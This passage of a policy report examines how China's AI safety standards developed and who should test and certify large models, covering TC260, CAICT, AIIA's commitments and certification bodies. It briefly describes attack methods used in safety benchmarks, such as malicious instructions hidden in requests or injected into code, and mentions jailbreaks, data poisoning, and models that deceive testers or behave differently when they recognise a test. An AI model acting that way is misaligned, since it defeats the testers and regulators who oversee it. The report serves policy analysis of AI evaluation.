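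### Did the CPPCC proposals influence any of this?

The dates rule out the simplest story, in which CPPCC members asked for standards and the government then began to write them.

| Date | Official work | CPPCC requests |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TC260's draft chatbot requirements | |
| January 2024 | MIIT's draft guidelines for AI standards | |
| February 2024 | TC260's final technical document | |
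| March 2024 | | Zhou: a national system of safety standards, and evaluations |
| September 2024 | Governance Framework 1.0 | |
| March 2025 | | Qi: mandatory security requirements. Zhou: room for error |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654 issued | |
| September 2025 | Governance Framework 2.0 | |
| March 2026 | | Qi: "red lines". Wang Jing: ethics rules and industry self-discipline |
| May 2026 | | A Shaanxi party committee: limits on agents' permissions |
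| September 2026 | Governance Framework 3.0 | |

TC260's draft came out almost five months before Zhou's 2024 proposal, but according to SESEC, the final document was officially released on 4 March, the day before China Electronics News summarised the proposal.

Some requests repeated what official texts already said. Wang Jing wanted industry associations to guide their members' self-discipline. Framework 1.0 had called for this eighteen months earlier, and went further by asking for industry conventions "that exceed regulatory requirements". It also listed the poisoned data and backdoors that Qi warned of in 2025. Qi and Wang may have read TC260's documents, or all three may have drawn on the same news about AI.

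In October 2023, China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for testing based on risk levels. Zhou asked for safety evaluations in March 2024, and that September Framework 1.0 proposed a testing system. TC260 wrote the framework to implement the initiative, so the timing alone doesn't show that Zhou's request influenced it.

Zhou's 2025 request for tolerance of "general mistakes" has a closer match in version 3.0, which promises new technology "room for tolerating and correcting errors" (*rongcuo jiucuo*) through regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test it under supervision. Version 1.0 had no such promise. But Chinese officials have used this phrase for years about cadres who make honest mistakes while carrying out reforms, so TC260 need not have taken it from Zhou. "Red lines" is an even more common phrase.

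The overlap on agents is more substantial. The Shaanxi committee wanted agents to have the fewest permissions they need and testers to look for malicious code, and four months later version 3.0 warned of excessive permissions and poisoned tools. These are standard precautions in computer security, so two groups could easily arrive at them separately. A connection would be more plausible if TC260 adopted a rarer idea, such as the committee's suggestion of small advance payments to users whom an agent has harmed. An official reply that named the proposal and the clause it had changed would be even stronger evidence.

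Companies can also influence a standard more directly, by helping to write it. Beijing Qihoo Technology, part of Zhou's 360 group, is not listed among the organisations that drafted the February 2024 document, but it is listed for GB/T 45654, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Qi An Xin is on neither list. The lists don't show who wrote which clause, and 360 could have joined without Zhou's proposal. Still, joining the drafting group gave his company a chance to argue over the wording, which a CPPCC proposal does not.

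## Who should test and certify large models?

CPPCC members have mostly not said who should test and certify large models, even when they asked for health checks or risk assessment platforms. The four main candidates are the developer, a commercial testing company, a state-linked institute, and an industry alliance that sets commitments and checks whether its members keep them. China already has some version of each. The cost row below is an estimate because testers rarely publish their prices.

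| | Developer | Commercial tester | State-linked institute | Industry alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete | Whatever the client allows | Whatever the developer allows | Mostly what members disclose |
| Expertise | Knows its own model best | Good on network security, often weaker on model behaviour | Strong at the leading institutes | Borrowed from members and CAICT |
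| Independence | None | Weak while the client chooses and pays | Better, but institutes work closely with developers | Weak, since the members are the companies |
| Cost to the company | Staff time | Fees, which weigh most on start-ups | Low if the state pays | Low |
| If the model fails | The company fixes it and tries again | The same, or it hires someone else | A poor score | No known penalty |

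### The developer, or a tester it pays

TC260's 2024 requirements let a provider assess its own chatbot or hire a third party. Self-testing has advantages because the developer has the training data and the model, and its engineers can fix a flaw the day they find it. Jia Kai adds in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that companies and the testers they hire have information that regulators lack, so everyone can learn more about the risks from their assessments.

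Jia, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also saw that companies left entirely to themselves may learn little, partly because nobody involved knows what to look for. TC260's list gives them a starting point. But Jia did not say how to judge whether an assessment is valid, or what should happen when the result is "non-compliant".

Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this problem, because the developer can hire several and submit only the best result. A chatbot that falls just short of TC260's pass mark might have a one in six chance of passing by luck. With three testers, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. The CAC could remove most of this advantage by requiring testers to send it every result directly.

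The state vets some of the companies that might do this work. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) offers a qualification for providers of AI security services, and its *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026) explains how to apply for the first level. The qualification applies to the company and does not certify the models it tests. Security companies such as 360 and Qi An Xin would be natural candidates for this market, though Zhou himself says most security companies lack the skills.

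### State-linked institutes

CAICT has the most developed safety tests of the MIIT institutes. It built its AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA and more than 30 organisations, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding a malicious instruction inside an innocent request. A separate set of over 15,000 items tests models that write code. CAICT creates these items by adding malicious instructions to fragments of open-source projects in nine programming languages.

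In its tests, CAICT found that language models hallucinate in more than 10% of their output, and models that also handle images or other media do so in more than 30%. There is no sign that these results kept any model off the market.

A second institute, the MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is building its own benchmark. On 13 July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help build it (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance. Its benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

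Within these, it will cover 31 risks in five categories. Testers will combine stress tests with automated fuzzing, which feeds a model unusual or altered inputs until it fails, and people will oversee the process. They will look for hallucinations, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). TC260's chatbot standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre may be reusing that list. If so, the benchmark could miss models that help with biological weapons or deceive their testers.

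The benchmark was unfinished in July, when the centre was still looking for partners, and there is no known announcement of its completion. Chen does not mention a pass mark or any consequence for a model that fails.

Inviting developers to help build the test brings in expertise, but it also lets them influence the questions. The centre has already helped draft TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to using AI safely, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. The centre could reduce the risk by developing the methods with companies and writing the final questions without them.

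Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more direct conflict of interest. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, but also trains its own large models, which makes it a rival of the companies whose models it would examine. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo argues that the laboratory's experience in both testing and training makes it a better tester. He found little public evidence that it can demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

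### What Chinese certificates cover

The Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA), part of SAMR, oversees certification in China. It writes the rules and authorises certification bodies to examine products or companies and issue certificates. Certification is compulsory for some products, including electric bicycles, prams and toys, for which CNCA updated the rules in a May 2026 notice.

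Since 1 July 2026, CNCA has required third-party certification before sale for 16 product categories, including fuse-links and car windows, whose manufacturers could previously declare their own compliance, according to SESEC's *Eleven CCC Implementation Rules Released for 16 Products* (2026). Developers can still open a chatbot to the public on the basis of their own assessment. This difference makes some sense because a chatbot, unlike a fuse, may change every month after it is tested.

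A company can have its management of AI certified instead of its models. The China Electronics Standardization Institute's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) describes the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a certifiable framework for managing AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against it. Auditors check, for example, who is responsible for AI risks and whether the company keeps reviewing them. A well-managed company can still release an unsafe model, so the certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

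CNCA's 2025 rules for quality management certification (*质量管理体系认证规则*) give an idea of what a serious scheme involves. They set requirements for certification bodies and their staff, and provide for an initial audit, later surveillance audits and recertification. An AI scheme would also need to test the models. One possible certifier is the China Cybersecurity Review, Certification and Market Regulation Big Data Center, which CSET's translation of GB/T 45654 lists among the drafters. The list also includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, so the center would be judging companies it had written the standard with.

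Some existing certificates and labels come close to covering model safety:

- CTTL, a testing laboratory that publishes on CAICT's website, gave the car-information company Autohome a certificate for its large model. It covers capability.
- The car maker Li Auto received a content-security certificate for its in-car model from an automotive committee of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, according to the trade article *Li Auto receives the first batch of automotive generative AI security evaluation* (2025). The article links it to GB/T 45654.
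- The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry created a voluntary label for the cybersecurity of internet-connected products in their *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026). CESI handles the filings.

Li Auto's certificate is the closest to a safety certificate for a large model, but an industry committee issued it, and it concerns content in a car. No known Chinese certificate covers the safety of a general-purpose large model, including the risks of misuse and loss of control.

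### AIIA's safety commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, as well as Zhou's 360 and iFlytek. The English text, in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), contains six promises:

1. Set up a safety team under a named leader, define "realistic" risk baselines, manage risks from development to deployment, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.
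2. Have specialists attack each model in search of weaknesses (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data from poisoning, and encrypt and control access to users' data and business secrets.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI runs on, carry out regular penetration tests, and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where its limits are and what risks it carries.
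6. Research risks at the frontier, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

Each company chooses its own baseline, and none of the six promises requires it to withhold a model that crosses that baseline. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, contrasts this with the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024, which centre on such red lines. He suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show support for AI.

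CAICT followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, such as red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. They averaged fewer than two and a half practices each for six promises, so most companies probably left some promises undocumented. By January 2026, the commitments had 22 signatories.

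Also in July 2025, CAICT led the launch of a successor text by the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation. It is stronger on misuse, calling for companies to guard against it in high-risk settings, but weaker on loss of control because it no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements".

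CAICT serves as AIIA's secretariat, and its president is the alliance's secretary-general. It also drafted the commitments, collects the disclosures and runs the benchmark. The companies are therefore regulating themselves, overseen by a ministry's research institute, which makes the promises harder to ignore than an ordinary trade association's code. CAICT would also largely carry out any check by the alliance.

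### Are promises enough?

Speed is a good argument for self-regulation, because AIIA can revise voluntary commitments much faster than TC260 can finish a national standard. Companies also know which precautions are practical. Singer describes voluntary commitments as a minimum, useful alongside regulation but no replacement for it, and points out that they have led to rules before. AIIA's working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which he considers a foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

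A company can sign a pledge, publish a description of its red team and still do very little red-teaming. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied American pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. AIIA has made progress on disclosure, but in January 2026 CAICT still described testing whether the disclosures are true as future work.

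Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that third parties should run repeatable tests, and that developers should keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography can prove some of this to an outsider without revealing the model or its data. Dong rejects a one-off certificate because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

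Dong concedes that the benchmarks and tools are far from settled, and the article is mainly about mistrust between China and the United States. But a Chinese hospital choosing a model has much the same problem as a foreign government, since neither can see inside the developer's company. AIIA's promises would be more useful to both as a checklist for an outside tester than as evidence of safety.

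### Content control, misuse and loss of control

Critics often say that Chinese safety tests are mostly about censorship, and there is a lot of evidence for this. In its introduction to the 2024 draft of the chatbot standard, CSET judged that the draft focused primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET included hate speech and pornography in this category, as well as criticism of Party rule. Enforcement has a similar emphasis. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

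Developers seem to have responded to these incentives. Alvin Wang Graylin (in Graylin and colleagues) found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and give it little priority as a research subject in its own right. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less computing power for tests. His account rests on conversations around one conference, and Chinese companies have an interest in blaming chip restrictions. Still, his account is consistent with the rules, which penalise a forbidden answer much more clearly than a failure to test for dangerous capabilities.

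But Chinese institutes do test for other dangers. By 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published SALAD-Bench, which, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. At that time, CAICT was also checking models' answers for "anti-human inclinations" and appeals for rights, well before the 2026 additions on deception and loss of control. A Beijing institute led by the researcher Zeng Yi has ForesightSafety Bench, part of its work on autonomous agents and catastrophic risks.

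China no longer tests models only for content. But developers don't have to run a weapons benchmark before a release just because a laboratory has published it. Tests for the worst dangers are mostly voluntary, and the CAC's known penalties mostly concern content.

### What an independent tester would need

An independent tester can find forbidden answers by questioning a public chatbot, but Triolo argues that serious evaluation also requires access to saved versions of the model from different stages of training and to data on its internal activity. Developers will worry about leaks, so the tester could work on the company's computers under supervision.

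The tester should publish its methods because, as CAICT acknowledges, Chinese institutions disagree about methods, data and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. It should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train their models to answer them, and it should report how many times it tested each model.

Financial conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a state institute may be reluctant to embarrass a national champion. Developers could all pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign testers at random. The tester's staff should not have helped to build the model or sell security software for it. This rule would often exclude 360 and Qi An Xin from testing their own customers' models.

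Finally, a tester must be able to fail a model, and failing must have consequences. The CAC could ensure this for public chatbots by accepting a filing only if an approved tester has passed the model. Models that companies keep for internal use would remain exempt. Agents may face a stronger requirement. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from a national research centre for industrial security, reports that in July 2026 the national standards administration added a mandatory standard on the security of agent applications to its drafting plan. If the final text requires independent testing, an agent that fails could not legally go on sale.
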